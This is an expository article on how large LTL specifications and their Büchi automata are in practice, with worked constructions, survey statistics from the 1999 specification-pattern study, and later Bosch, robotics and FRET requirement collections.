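# How large temporal specifications and their Büchi automata are in practice

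## From a temporal formula to a Büchi automaton, and where the exponential comes from

Model checking is an automatic method for verifying hardware and software. An engineer supplies a property that the system should have and a finite model of the system, which lists its possible states and the steps between them. A program called a model checker then checks whether every possible execution of the model has the property. Many systems worth checking, such as communication protocols, circuits and schedulers, run without end, so the property has to describe infinite executions. A common language for writing such properties is linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced to computer science in 1977.

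Vardi and Wolper (1986), in *An Automata-Theoretic Approach to Automatic Program Verification*, based model checking on a translation from any LTL formula to a finite automaton that accepts exactly the executions satisfying it. Once a checker has that automaton, the rest of its work is a graph search. The automaton can be exponentially larger than the formula, so a formula of 30 symbols could in principle lead to an automaton with about a billion states. Whether the formulas people write cause such growth is an empirical question, and judging the evidence requires knowing what the automaton's states represent and which formulas a checker actually has to translate.

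### Three formulas and their size

LTL treats an execution as an infinite sequence of states. Each state is described by atomic propositions, which are statements such as "process 1 is in its critical section" that are true or false in that state and that the logic does not break down further. Besides the ordinary connectives (¬ for not, ∧ for and, ∨ for or, → for implies), LTL has temporal operators. The formula X p means that p holds in the next state. The formula p U q ("p until q") means that q holds now or in some later state, and that p holds in every state from now until just before that one. The two most common operators, F and G, are abbreviations. F p ("eventually p") is short for true U p, and G p ("always p") is short for ¬F¬p.

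G ¬p means that p never happens. In *Verification*, Esparza, Kupferman and Vardi illustrate it with mutual exclusion, where p means that two processes are using a shared resource at the same time. G(q → F r) means that whenever q holds, r holds then or later. If q is a request and r a response, this means that every request gets a response. GF p means that p holds infinitely often, because at every point of the execution p holds then or later. Engineers mostly use it for fairness conditions, for instance that the scheduler never stops giving a process its turn. FG p, with the operators reversed, is much stronger and means that from some point on p holds forever.

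A finite prefix of an execution can refute G ¬p by reaching a state where p holds, but no finite prefix can refute G(q → F r) or GF p, because the required r or p could still occur later. The automata therefore have to read infinite inputs.

The size of a formula is the number of operators and propositions in it, so G ¬p and GF p have size 3 and the response property G(q → F r) has size 5. Esparza and colleagues instead count distinct subformulas, so a repeated part counts once, and p ∧ ((X p) U q) has six symbols but only five distinct subformulas. With enough repetition, this count can be as low as the logarithm of the written length. Gastin and Oddoux, in *Fast LTL to Büchi Automata Translation*, rewrite each formula to reduce its number of temporal operators before translating it, because the complexity of their algorithm depends on that number. The response property has five symbols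 and five distinct subformulas but only two temporal operators, so a reader needs to know which of these a published length refers to.

### Büchi automata and the check

A Büchi automaton has finitely many states, one initial and some accepting. Each transition carries a condition on the atomic propositions, such as q ∧ ¬r. The automaton reads an execution one system state at a time, and at each step it may take any transition whose condition is true of the current system state. If several transitions qualify, several runs are possible, and if none does, the run fails. The automaton accepts the execution if at least one run visits an accepting state infinitely often. An ordinary finite automaton accepts a word if a run ends in an accepting state, but an infinite execution has no last state, so the Büchi automaton uses the "infinitely often" condition instead.

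Some formulas require an automaton that can have several runs on the same input. Vardi, in *An Automata-Theoretic Approach to Linear Temporal Logic*, gives a two-state automaton for FG p, the property that p eventually holds forever. The automaton can stay in its initial state on any input, and whenever p holds it can also move to an accepting state, where the run can continue only while p holds. Some run can therefore stay in the accepting state forever exactly when FG p is true. No deterministic Büchi automaton, which has a single possible next state for each input, can recognise FG p.

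With such an automaton the standard check of a model M against a property φ has four steps.

1. Negate the property. The formula ¬φ describes exactly the forbidden executions.
2. Translate ¬φ into a Büchi automaton A.
3. Form the product of M and A. Its states are pairs (s, a) of a model state and an automaton state. There is a step from (s, a) to (s′, a′) when the model can go from s to s′ and the automaton has a transition from a to a′ whose condition is true in s.
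4. Search the product for a cycle that is reachable from the start and contains an accepting state of A.

If such a cycle exists, following the path to it and then repeating the cycle forever gives an execution of the model that violates φ, which the checker prints as a counterexample. If there is none, every execution satisfies φ. The search takes time linear in the size of the product, which has at most as many states as the number in M times the number in A. Duret-Lutz (2014), in *LTL Translation Improvements in Spot 1.0*, observes that a smaller automaton generally leads to a smaller product and a faster check, which is why translator developers compete to produce smaller automata.

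The negation comes before the translation because negating a formula adds only one symbol, while complementing a Büchi automaton is an exponential operation. Vardi points out that translating φ and then complementing the automaton would be doubly exponential, since the translation is exponential too.

### The response property worked through

The negation of G(q → F r) is F ¬(q → F r). An implication fails only when its left side holds and its right side does not, so this is equivalent to F(q ∧ ¬F r), and therefore to F(q ∧ G ¬r). In words, a request occurs at some point, and no response occurs from then on.

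To build the automaton, a translator unfolds each temporal operator into a part about the present state and a part about the next one. "Eventually χ" means that χ holds now or "eventually χ" holds in the next state. "Always ¬r" means that ¬r holds now and "always ¬r" holds in the next state. Unfolding F(q ∧ G ¬r) gives two possibilities. Either the present state is unconstrained and F(q ∧ G ¬r) must hold in the next state, or q ∧ ¬r holds now and G ¬r must hold in the next state. Unfolding G ¬r leaves only G ¬r for the next state, so the finished automaton has two states, which can be labeled with the formulas that remain to be satisfied.

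The initial state, F(q ∧ G ¬r), has a transition to itself on any input and another to the state G ¬r on q ∧ ¬r. The state G ¬r has a single transition, to itself on ¬r, so a run cannot continue if r holds there. Only G ¬r is accepting. If the initial state were accepting too, a run could stay there forever and be accepted without an unanswered request ever occurring.

A toy server illustrates the product. It has three states: idle, where neither q nor r holds; pending, where only q holds; and serving, where only r holds. From idle it can stay or move to pending, from pending it can stay or move to serving, and from serving it returns to idle. There are six pairs of server state and automaton state, five of them reachable. One reachable pair combines pending with G ¬r, and it has a step back to itself because the server can stay in pending, where r is false. That loop goes through an accepting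 state, so the checker reports a violation, an execution in which the server moves from idle to pending and stays there forever.

Suppose the designer now removes the option of staying in pending. The automaton can enter the state G ¬r only on a request, and the server's next state is then always serving. Because r holds in that state, the automaton has no transition to take and the run ends. No accepting cycle remains, so the server satisfies the property.

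### Where the exponential comes from

Two states were enough because only two sets of obligations ever arose. In general, a state of the automaton records a set of subformulas that have yet to be satisfied, and a formula with n subformulas has 2^n such sets. Wolper's *Constructing Automata from Temporal Logic Formulas* begins with a construction that takes all these sets as states except those that are obviously inconsistent, such as a set that contains a conjunction but not both of its parts. F(q ∧ G ¬r) has five subformulas, counting ¬r as one, and therefore 32 sets, of which 20 pass Wolper's rules, though the automaton needs only two states. For Wolper's own example, F p, the full construction gives four states, a construction that creates states only when a transition leads to them gives three, and the smallest automaton has two.

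The earliest direct translation, from 1983, built every possible state, so it was exponential even in the best case. Wolper, one of its inventors, recalls that it was fairly clear the method could do better on many formulas, but that nobody wrote this down, probably because it seemed trivial and didn't affect the complexity results. A description of a practical version appeared in 1995.

Some formulas do need the exponentially many sets. For example, F p₁ ∧ F p₂ ∧ … ∧ F pₙ requires each of n events to happen at least once. The events may come in any order, so the automaton has to keep track of which ones have not yet happened, and there are 2^n possibilities. For ten events, the formula has 29 symbols and the automaton has at least 1,024 states, whatever translator one uses. Esparza and colleagues give a similar example, an automaton that must check that each of n letters occurs somewhere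 three times in a row, which grows for the same reason.

The automaton must also reject runs that postpone forever what an "until" or "eventually" requires. A standard way to do this is to check these requirements in turn, which multiplies the number of states by roughly the number of requirements. Gastin and Oddoux get a bound of n · 2^n states this way, where n is at most the size of the formula. In asymptotic notation, the automaton has 2^O(|φ|) states, where |φ| is the size of the formula. The whole check takes time proportional to |M| · 2^O(|φ|), which is linear in the size of the model, |M|, and exponential in the size of the formula. The problem is also PSPACE-complete in the formula, so no known algorithm avoids exponential time on every input.

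No formula of a given size needs more states than this bound, but a typical formula may need far fewer. The negations of the three examples above are F p, F(q ∧ G ¬r) and FG ¬p, and each has an automaton with two states. We can estimate how many states real specifications need only by examining them.

### The argument that specifications are short

The classical defence of LTL model checking dates from a 1980s dispute over whether to use LTL or branching-time logic, which describes the tree of possible futures rather than single executions. CTL, the best-known branching-time logic, has a checking algorithm that is linear in both the model and the formula, so LTL checking looked slow by comparison. In 1985, Lichtenstein and Pnueli answered with an algorithm that runs in time |M| · 2^|φ| and argued that it was efficient in practice. Sherman and Pnueli (1990) restate this argument in *Model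 Checking for Linear Temporal Logic*, calling the algorithm "practically efficient" because the property is usually small and the worst case rarely happens.

Sherman and Pnueli then tried to supply evidence. They wrote two LTL checkers and ran them on two mutual exclusion algorithms. One checker built the graph of the program's states and combined it with a structure for the negated property, much as in the four steps above. The other encoded the entire program in the formula and tested whether the result was satisfiable. For the simpler algorithm with four processes, the graph-based checker took 5.61 seconds for the safety property and 8.75 seconds for the liveness property (that a process which asks for the resource eventually gets it). The formula-based checker took 18.67 and 78.94 seconds, and with six processes it took 698 and 8,125 seconds.

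So it is better to keep the program, which is the long description, on the side where growth is linear. In the formula-based runs, each added process multiplied the number of nodes by at least four, which gives an idea of how fast that side grows. But Sherman and Pnueli varied only the number of processes and used a few short properties throughout, so their experiment left the exponent more or less untested.

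Later authors mostly repeat the claim. Vardi considers a bound reasonable if it is polynomial in the program and exponential in the specification, because the specification "is usually rather short", and he cites Lichtenstein and Pnueli for this. Wolper goes further and concludes that the exponential is "of little practical significance", because the formulas in specifications are "almost always very short" and worst-case bounds are only worst-case bounds. He grants that pathological cases exist, such as a formula that encodes a binary counter. But he thinks it highly unlikely that anyone specifying a program with a fixed number of propositions would come upon a family of formulas for which the exponential is unavoidable, and he invites doubtful readers to try to construct one.

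This argument requires both that typical formulas are fairly short and that their automata stay far below the exponential bound for their length. Short formulas alone would not be enough, because the crude bound of 2^n is already about a million states at size 20. Wolper can cite experiments with translators to support the second claim. None of these statements includes data on how long the formulas in real specifications are.

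### One requirement at a time

A specification is usually a list of requirements, all of which the system must meet. The checker can take them one by one, because a model satisfies a formula when every execution does, and so it satisfies φ₁ ∧ φ₂ exactly when it satisfies φ₁ and φ₂ separately. A hundred response properties joined by ∧ make a formula of 599 symbols, for which the upper bound on the automaton's size is too large to be informative. Checked separately, they take a hundred runs, each with a two-state automaton. The length that matters for the exponential is therefore often that of the longest single requirement. Sometimes even that requirement can be split, because G(φ₁ ∧ φ₂) is equivalent to G φ₁ ∧ G φ₂.

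Disjunctions do not split like this. Even if every execution satisfies φ₁ ∨ φ₂, some may satisfy only φ₁ and others only φ₂, in which case the model satisfies neither formula on its own.

Checking a conjunction takes a relatively small automaton because the checker translates the negation, and the negation of φ₁ ∧ φ₂ is the disjunction ¬φ₁ ∨ ¬φ₂. For a disjunction, the translation can put two automata side by side and let a run start in either, so their sizes add. For a conjunction, both automata have to run at once. Vardi's construction does this with pairs of states, in two copies to keep track of acceptance, so the sizes multiply. The formula F p₁ ∧ … ∧ F p₁₀ from above has an automaton with 1,024 states, but its negation is G ¬p₁ ∨ … ∨ G ¬p₁₀, whose automaton needs only one state for each event and perhaps one more to start in. The large automaton appears only when somebody has to translate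 the conjunction itself, which happens in three common situations.

A model checker has to consider a property's assumptions together. Peterson's mutual exclusion algorithm, which Sherman and Pnueli use as an example, guarantees that a waiting process gets its turn only if neither process stops running altogether. The property to check is then an implication, (ρ₁ ∧ … ∧ ρₙ) → φ, where each ρ is an assumption. Its negation, ρ₁ ∧ … ∧ ρₙ ∧ ¬φ, keeps the assumptions joined by ∧. The checker can't try them one at a time, because a genuine counterexample has to satisfy all of them, and with one left out the checker may report a failure that cannot occur. If φ is itself a list of requirements, that side can still be split. Adding a single fairness assumption, GF p, to the response property increases Gastin and Oddoux's automaton only from two states to three, but De Wulf, Doyen and colleagues, in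 *Antichains*, describe specifications of this form as "usually very large" and say that engineers want them particularly while debugging.

De Wulf and colleagues give checking requirements for contradictions as the other reason for wanting algorithms that cope with large formulas. G p and F ¬p are each satisfiable, but no execution satisfies both, and inspecting either formula alone would not reveal the conflict. A consistency check determines whether any execution satisfies φ₁ ∧ … ∧ φₙ. The check does not negate the formula, and there is no model to make up most of the input, so the formula is the entire input.

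Finally, synthesis means building a controller automatically from the specification instead of checking one that an engineer has written. Vardi describes it as an infinite game in which the program and its environment take turns moving, and the program must satisfy the specification whatever the environment does. A specification can be satisfiable and still be impossible to enforce. For example, G p is satisfiable, but no program can enforce it if the environment can make p false on its own moves, though it can still enforce GF p by making p true on each of its own moves. One controller must meet all the requirements at once, and two controllers that each meet one requirement cannot in general be combined into one that meets both. The classical procedures also need a deterministic automaton. Since Büchi automata cannot always be made deterministic, these procedures use a more general acceptance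 condition. Converting a Büchi automaton with n states into a deterministic automaton of that kind can produce 2^O(n log n) states, and n may already be exponential in the length of the formula.

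## The 1999 survey of 555 property specifications

*Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification*, a 1999 paper by Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett, reports on 555 specifications written for model checkers and similar tools. They knew of no other study of this kind. They suspected that most properties people write are instances of a few recurring forms, so that a short catalogue of ready-made formulas could spare engineers from mastering temporal logic. The paper doesn't give formula sizes, but a formula's size mostly follows from its form, and the survey gives the number of specifications of each form.

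### Collecting and sorting

Dwyer and colleagues took specifications from published verification papers, wrote to researchers who had built or used verification tools, and posted requests to mailing lists and newsgroups. They added student projects from two runs of Dwyer's graduate course. The 555 specifications came from at least 35 sources and covered areas including hardware and communication protocols, user interfaces, control systems, avionics, operating systems and databases.

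They then compared each specification by hand with their catalogue. Each catalogue entry combines a pattern, such as "every request gets a response", with a scope, which is the part of the execution where the pattern has to hold. Most specifications were catalogue formulas with the user's own propositions filled in. They also counted a specification as a match if it was logically equivalent to a catalogue formula, as ¬F P is to G ¬P, or if it was a close variant of one. The variants included 41 response properties that forbid some other event between the request and the response, and 8 that require the response in the next state. They classified another 13 specifications, which said that P holds infinitely often, as "P always holds" with "eventually P" in place of P.

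About 10 specifications were plainly wrong: the formula either did not match its English description or made no sense. Where the intention was clear and fitted a pattern, Dwyer and colleagues counted the specification under that pattern.

### Eight patterns and five scopes

Of the 555 specifications, 511 (92%) matched one of eight patterns. P and S stand for conditions on a single state, either atomic propositions or Boolean combinations of them.

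| Pattern | Meaning | Global scope | Other scopes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response | an S follows every P | 241 | 4 | 245 |
| Universality | P holds throughout | 110 | 9 | 119 |
| Absence | P never holds | 41 | 44 | 85 |
| Existence | P holds at least once | 12 | 14 | 26 |
| Precedence | P occurs only if S has occurred first | 25 | 1 | 26 |
| Response chain | response, with sequences of events | 8 | 0 | 8 |
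| Precedence chain | precedence, with sequences of events | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Bounded existence | P occurs a limited number of times | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| No pattern | | | | 44 |

Response, universality and absence make up about 80% of the collection.

Of the 555 specifications, 438 (79%) use the global scope, which is the whole execution. They make up 86% of the specifications that matched a pattern. The scope "before R" (8 specifications) ends when R first holds, and "after Q" (25) begins when Q first holds. "Between Q and R" (29) covers every stretch that begins with Q and ends with R. "After Q until R" (11) covers those stretches too, as well as any that begins with Q and in which R never holds. A stretch includes the state where it begins but not the one where it ends.

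Specifications rarely combined a complicated scope with a complicated pattern. Of the 73 specifications with a scope other than global, 67 were absence, universality or existence properties. Seventeen of the 40 possible combinations of pattern and scope did not occur.

### What the common patterns cost

Specification Patterns' *Property Pattern Mappings for LTL*, a page on the project's website, gives an LTL formula for every pattern and scope. Some of the formulas use the weak until, W, which differs from U in that its right-hand side need not ever become true. In ¬P W S, for example, P stays false until S holds, or forever if S never does. With W counted as one operator and each placeholder as one proposition, the most frequent properties have these sizes, and automata with the following numbers of states recognise their negations:

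| Property | In the survey | Formula | Size | Temporal operators | States for the negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response, global | 241 | G(P → F S) | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Universality, global | 110 | G P | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Absence, global | 41 | G ¬P | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Precedence, global | 25 | ¬P W S | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Absence between Q and R | 18 | G((Q ∧ ¬R ∧ F R) → (¬P U R)) | 13 | 3 | 4 |
| Existence, global | 12 | F P | 2 | 1 | 1 |
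| Absence after Q | 12 | G(Q → G ¬P) | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Absence after Q until R | 9 | G((Q ∧ ¬R) → (¬P W R)) | 10 | 2 | 3 |

The median formula has five symbols, and this is true however long the 44 unmatched specifications are.

The negation of global absence is F P. Its automaton stays in the initial state on any input, can move to an accepting state when P holds, and then stays there on any input. Global response is the property from the worked example of the server, so the automaton for its negation also has two states. The five global properties in the table together account for 429 specifications. Up to 49 of those are the response variants, whose negations need a third state. The negations of the other roughly 380 specifications, more than two thirds of the collection, need one or two states.

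A scope makes the automaton larger. Absence between Q and R is violated when a stretch begins, P occurs in it, and R then ends it. The negated formula is F(Q ∧ ¬R ∧ F R ∧ ¬(¬P U R)), and four states are enough to recognise it:

1. In the initial state no stretch is under consideration. The automaton can stay there on any input. On Q ∧ ¬R it can also move, to state 2 if P is false and directly to state 3 if P is true.
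2. A stretch has begun and P has not occurred. The automaton stays on ¬P ∧ ¬R and moves to state 3 on P ∧ ¬R. If R holds, there is no transition and the run ends, because the stretch is over and P did not occur in it.
3. P has occurred, but the stretch counts only if R ends it. The automaton stays on ¬R and moves to state 4 on R.
4. The violation is complete. This state is accepting, and the automaton stays in it on any input.

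State 3 is needed only because the formula contains F R. With the scope "after Q until R", the first P is already a violation, so three states are enough.

This formula has size 13, so the crude bound of 2^n would allow 8,192 states, but its automaton needs four. The few obligations the formula creates come up in a fixed order, first Q, then P, then R, so the automaton only has to record how far the sequence has got.

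The placeholders can make a formula much longer without adding any states to its automaton. One specification in the survey requires that exactly one of a semaphore's four places be occupied at any time. It lists the four permitted combinations in full and comes to 44 symbols, for which the crude bound is about 18 trillion states. Its only temporal operator is the G at the front. The automaton for the negation has two states, because it checks the whole Boolean condition on a single state of the system and carries nothing over to the next. For specifications like this one, the number of temporal operators is a much better guide to the automaton's size than the number of symbols.

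In *GR(1) Synthesis for LTL Specification Patterns* (2015), Maoz and Ringert independently calculated automaton sizes for the whole catalogue, which has 55 formulas for its 40 combinations because the chain patterns come in several versions. They wanted to use the patterns for synthesis, so they looked for the smallest deterministic Büchi automaton for each property rather than its negation. They found one for 52 of the formulas, each with at most eight states, including the state for runs that have already failed. The other three formulas have no deterministic Büchi automaton, but only one specification in the survey has any of those forms. Of the 55 negations, 41 have a deterministic Büchi automaton, also with at most eight states.

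### The elevator formula

Dwyer and colleagues open their paper with a property that is much harder to write down. Between a call at some floor and the opening of the doors there, the elevator may arrive at that floor at most twice. With c for the call, a for "the elevator is at the floor" and o for "the doors are open", the LTL formula is

G((c ∧ F o) → ((¬a ∧ ¬o) U (o ∨ ((a ∧ ¬o) U (o ∨ ((¬a ∧ ¬o) U (o ∨ ((a ∧ ¬o) U (o ∨ (¬a U o))))))))))

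The elevator formula has 40 symbols and seven temporal operators, including five nested untils. Each until describes one phase of the elevator's movement: away from the floor, at the floor, away again, at the floor again, and away until the doors open. Dwyer and colleagues use the formula to show that such formulas are hard to read and harder to write correctly. It is also the only bounded existence property in the collection.

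The automaton for its negation is still small, with eight states: an initial state, a state for "called, and not at the floor yet", five states for the alternation between being at the floor and away from it up to the third arrival, and an accepting state for when the doors then open. Maoz and Ringert also give eight as the number of states in the smallest deterministic automaton for the property itself. Allowing one more arrival adds 15 symbols to the formula and two states to the automaton, so the growth is linear. The deep nesting in this formula describes a fixed sequence of phases. The automaton for the conjunction F p₁ ∧ … ∧ F pₙ grows exponentially, even though that formula has no nesting.

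Even a small automaton can be hard to compute. The file *patterns.pml* in Debian's package for the model checker Spin contains the catalogue in Spin's input language, with all five "at most twice" formulas disabled. According to comments in the file, Spin can take a while to translate the global and "before" versions and runs out of memory on the other three, including the "between" version used for the elevator. The brackets differ slightly from the original, so the formulas are not identical, but they are about as long and as deeply nested.

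Maoz and Ringert found a similar gap with a response chain in the scope "after Q until R". One translator produced a deterministic automaton with 2,184 states and another produced one with 40, both using a more general acceptance condition than Büchi's. The smallest deterministic Büchi automaton has six states. This kind of blowup comes from the translator rather than the property, but it still affects anyone who wants to check the property. It would have affected very few people in the survey, because the response chain never occurs there with that scope and "at most twice" occurs only once.

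Developers have since used the 55 formulas as a test set for translators, for example in CISPA's *Minimization of Non-deterministic Büchi Automata using Bound Language Inclusion Checking*. The test set contains each formula once, so global response is one case in 55, although it made up 43% of the surveyed specifications.

### Whose specifications they were

More than half of the specifications, 304, came from Dwyer and colleagues, their collaborators and their students, and the other 251 came from everyone else. The project published the two groups separately in *Survey Data* (1998). In both groups, the largest categories were, in order, response, universality, absence and no pattern. The first group used scopes other than global more often, and more of its specifications fell outside the catalogue. If its large share skews the survey, it probably makes specifications look more complicated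 than they were elsewhere.

Publication probably biases the sample in the other direction, toward short formulas. Researchers tend to choose properties that they can explain in a sentence and print on a line, and an engineer whose formula was too large for the translator had no result to publish. The collection doesn't show how many such formulas there were. Later surveys of requirements that companies wrote for their own products are a better guide on this point.

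Many of the specifications were also written in formalisms other than LTL, including regular expressions and the branching-time logic CTL. Specification Patterns' *Survey of Property Specifications* shows how loosely people treated the distinction between LTL and CTL. Its sample entry is labelled LTL, but the formula, which says that pressing a landing button guarantees that the lift will arrive with its doors open, is in CTL. For the response pattern this makes little difference, because AG(P → AF S) in CTL means the same as G(P → F S) in LTL. But checking a CTL specification did not require a Büchi automaton, so for those specifications the sizes above indicate how much work it would take to check an equivalent LTL formula.

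The same entry stands for a class of specifications, one for each floor. Because the survey lists such properties individually, its support for the claim that specifications are short applies only where a checker can handle them one at a time. It has little bearing on consistency checks and synthesis.

The paper does not describe the 44 specifications that matched no pattern, and some of them could have large automata. By 2001 the project had looked at more than 600 specifications. *Specifying Temporal Patterns*, a page about the Bandera specification language, reports that over 94% matched a pattern and over 70% were universality or response properties, up from 66% in the original 555. For the matched share to exceed 94%, either the collection must have grown to more than 730 or some of the 44 must have since been matched to a pattern.

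### What changed once a catalogue existed

Dwyer and colleagues also split the 304 specifications from their own circle into 165 written before the pattern system existed and 139 written afterwards. The share with a scope other than global rose from 5% to 33%, and several of the more complex patterns, such as chains, appeared only in the later group. All 139 later specifications matched a pattern, as one would expect, since their writers had the catalogue at hand. Without them, the share of all surveyed specifications that matched falls from 92% to 89%.

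The change in scopes matters more for size. About 46 of the 139 specifications from this group have a restricted scope, which is well over half of the survey's 73. About 6% of the other 416 specifications have a restricted scope.

The samples are small, as Dwyer and colleagues point out, and students who had just learned about scopes may have been keen to use them. But the obvious explanation is that people had wanted such properties before and found them too hard to write. "P never happens between Q and R" is easy to say in English, but its formula has three temporal operators and a condition, F R, that is easy to forget. With a catalogue, the user looks up the formula and fills in P, Q and R. Bandera went further and let users write the pattern in structured English, which it translated into LTL.

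If that is right, the formulas of the 1990s were short partly because people could write only so much temporal logic by hand, and formulas written by tools should be longer. For the patterns in this survey, the longer formulas add few automaton states. Adding a "between" scope to an absence property lengthens the formula from 3 symbols to 13 and enlarges the automaton for its negation from two states to four.

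## Requirement collections from industry and robotics

Most of the specifications in the 1999 survey came from researchers and students. Researchers have since collected requirements from a car supplier, a bank, robot developers and an aircraft manufacturer. Most of these are about as short as the published ones, and many have the same form. The main difference is that companies often put numbers in their requirements, such as a time limit in milliseconds or a maximum number of calls per hour. LTL has no compact way to write such a number, and spelling it out can make a formula thousands of symbols long.

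### Car components at Bosch

In 2005, Konrad and Cheng added patterns for deadlines and durations to the 1999 catalogue and gave every pattern a fixed English wording that a program can translate into logic. Post, Menzel and Podelski, in *Applying Restricted English Grammar on Automotive Requirements*, tested whether these patterns could express automotive requirements at Bosch. They took one project from each of five areas, including engine control and driver assistance, and asked its engineers for a representative requirements document. From each document they randomly picked one chapter that specified behaviour, which gave them 289 requirements in total. They then removed headings, duplicates and statements that did not specify behaviour, which left 245.

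A requirements engineer could not express 39 of the 245 requirements with the patterns. Of these, 25 required that something be possible, such as starting the engine when the gear is in P. LTL cannot express this either, because an LTL formula constrains every execution, whereas these requirements need only one suitable execution to exist. Eight were too vague to formalise, five described the look of the product, and one concerned several control units although the project covered only one. None of the 39 was too long or too deeply nested to express.

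The other 206 either matched a pattern or described data, such as the layout of an error record, which needs no formula of its own. Most requirements needed exactly one pattern. None needed bounded existence or a chain, whose formulas are among the longest in the catalogue. The engineer needed timed patterns in all five projects, but hardly at all in the one at the earliest stage of development.

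Post and colleagues also had an experienced engineer and an outsider classify the same 30 requirements. They agreed well (0.86 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement), and where they differed, the engineer tended to use knowledge that the text left out. One requirement was to use the voltage reported by the car's data bus if the local measurement is unavailable. The outsider wrote a formula of the form G(a → b), which has four symbols. The engineer knew that the rule matters only when an error occurs and the bus is on, and wrote G((a ∧ e ∧ ¬o) → b), which has nine. The automaton for the negated formula has two states in both cases, so the longer condition adds none, as with the semaphore formula in the 1999 survey.

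Post and Hoenicke (2012), in *Formalization and Analysis of Real-Time Requirements*, examined 16 more sets of requirements at Bosch. Each set covered one component, and together they contained 497 requirements. About two thirds of the requirements had the form "if P holds, then S holds as well" or were response properties, with or without a deadline. Without a deadline, the formulas for these requirements have four or five symbols and their negations have two-state automata, like the most common properties in the 1999 survey. Precedence occurred once. Post and Hoenicke chose sets that contained real-time requirements, so their sample can't show how common deadlines are at Bosch.

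### Robots, spacecraft and aircraft

In *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions* (2019), Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues built a similar catalogue for mobile robots. They searched 306 robotics papers, found 245 requirements about movement and derived 22 patterns. They then compared the catalogue with 1,216 LTL formulas from 11 robot applications written for Spectra, a development tool for robot controllers.

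Of these formulas, 318 require a reaction in the same step, G(p → q), and 482 require one in the next step, G(p → X q). Another 127 describe only the initial state and contain no temporal operator. The reaction formulas have four or five symbols, counting each condition as one, and the Büchi automata for their negations need two or three states. Menghi and colleagues report that the catalogue covers 92% of the formulas. At first only 424 formulas, or 35%, matched. They reached 92% partly by adding patterns that the collection itself suggested, and 95 formulas were still too complex to match.

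People also use robot missions differently from the properties in the earlier sections. A planner looks for an execution that satisfies the mission, so it has to translate the formula itself, not its negation. The number of states then depends heavily on the kind of mission. Each of the following formulas, built from the catalogue's templates, has 29 symbols. The state counts assume that the robot is in one place at a time.

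| Mission | Formula | States |
|---|---|---|
| Visit ten locations in any order | F l₁ ∧ F l₂ ∧ … ∧ F l₁₀ | 1,024 |
| Visit ten locations in sequence | F(l₁ ∧ F(l₂ ∧ … F l₁₀)) | 11 |
| Patrol two locations, strictly alternating | GF(l₁ ∧ F l₂) ∧ (¬l₂ U l₁) ∧ G(l₂ → X(¬l₂ U l₁)) ∧ G(l₁ → X(¬l₁ U l₂)) | 3 |

If the order of visits is prescribed, the automaton only has to record how many locations the robot has reached. A visit in any order is the conjunction of "eventually" formulas discussed earlier, so the exponential case does occur in missions people give robots. It was not common in the Spectra files, where 70 formulas contained a visit, and small missions still need few states. In a supermarket scenario that Menghi and colleagues developed with industrial partners, the robot has four locations to check, and visiting them in any order takes 16 states.

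*Towards A Catalogue of Requirement Patterns for Space Robotic Missions* (Etumi, Taylor and Farrell, 2025) collects 116 requirements from 14 publications about systems such as Mars rovers and the free-flying robots on the International Space Station. Existing robot patterns fitted 41 of them, and 34 of those were reactions. Another 52 needed a variant of an existing pattern, often one restricted to a mode of operation, and 18 fitted one of five new patterns. The most common new pattern, with 11 instances, describes a mission that passes through fixed phases. Only two of the 116 requirements involved probabilities, which LTL cannot express.

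Etumi and colleagues wrote their requirements in FRET, a NASA tool that turns structured English into temporal logic. FRET is in current use. *Plenty to FRET About* (2026), which formalises requirements for a robot that helps people dress, lists applications in aerospace, robotics and medical devices. FRET makes it possible to test the 1999 survey's suggestion that tools will generate longer formulas than people write.

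Mavridou, Bourbouh and colleagues, in *The Ten Lockheed Martin Cyber-Physical Challenges*, used FRET on ten problems based on flight control and vehicle management. Lockheed Martin published the problems to test verification tools, so they are realistic examples rather than an actual aircraft's documents. FRET offered 112 sentence templates at the time, and seven were enough for all ten problems. All ten used the simplest template, "the system shall always satisfy R", and six used no other.

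For most of the seven templates, FRET's formulas are short. The exception, which only the autopilot problem needed, has the form "in mode M, when P becomes true, the system shall always satisfy R". It means that R must hold from that moment until the mode ends. FRET's formula for it uses operators that look back in time, such as "since" and "in the previous step", and has about 175 symbols. Mavridou and colleagues warn that a formula this complex may cause trouble for analysis tools. But an equivalent formula has only nine symbols:

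G((M ∧ P) → (R W ¬M))

An automaton for the negation needs three states: no relevant P so far, P has occurred and R has held since, and R has failed. The property is no harder to recognise than "absence after Q until R", but the generated formula is about twenty times as long as necessary, and a translator still has to find the small automaton.

In these problems, the models were a greater obstacle than the formulas. The models contained up to 1,357 blocks of Simulink, a graphical language for control systems, and some used square roots and trigonometric functions, which solvers handle badly.

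### What a deadline costs

One of the Bosch requirements is that the infrared lamps must be on within ten seconds of a diagnostic request. The usual response formula, G(p → F q), would allow them to come on an hour later. An LTL execution is a sequence of states without durations, so an engineer has to decide how much time one step represents and express the deadline as a number of steps.

If a step is 1 millisecond (ms), "q within 10 ms of p" means that q holds in the same state as p or in one of the next ten. The formula uses one X for each step:

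G(p → (q ∨ X(q ∨ X(q ∨ … X q))))

A deadline of k steps takes k nested X operators and 3k + 4 symbols in total. With steps of 1 ms, a deadline of 10 ms takes 34 symbols. Writing the same condition without nesting, as q ∨ X q ∨ XX q and so on, takes more symbols because each alternative repeats all the X operators of the one before it. For a deadline of 1 second, the nested version has 1,000 X operators and the unnested version has 500,500.

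The negation means that p holds at some point and that q is false in that state and in the next k states. Its automaton works as follows for k = 10:

1. In the initial state, the automaton can stay on any input. On p ∧ ¬q it can also move to the first of ten counting states.
2. In each counting state, ¬q leads to the next one. If q holds, there is no transition and the run ends, because the response came in time.
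3. From the tenth counting state, ¬q leads to an accepting state, where the automaton stays on any input.

That makes 12 states, or k + 2 in general. This is the minimum, because an automaton with fewer states would have to be in the same state at two points of its count. It could then skip the steps in between and report a violation before the deadline had passed.

| Deadline | Steps of 1 ms | Symbols in the formula | States for the negation |
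|---|---|---|---|
| 10 ms | 10 | 34 | 12 |
| 1 s | 1,000 | 3,004 | 1,002 |
| 10 s | 10,000 | 30,004 | 10,002 |
| 15 min | 900,000 | 2,700,004 | 900,002 |

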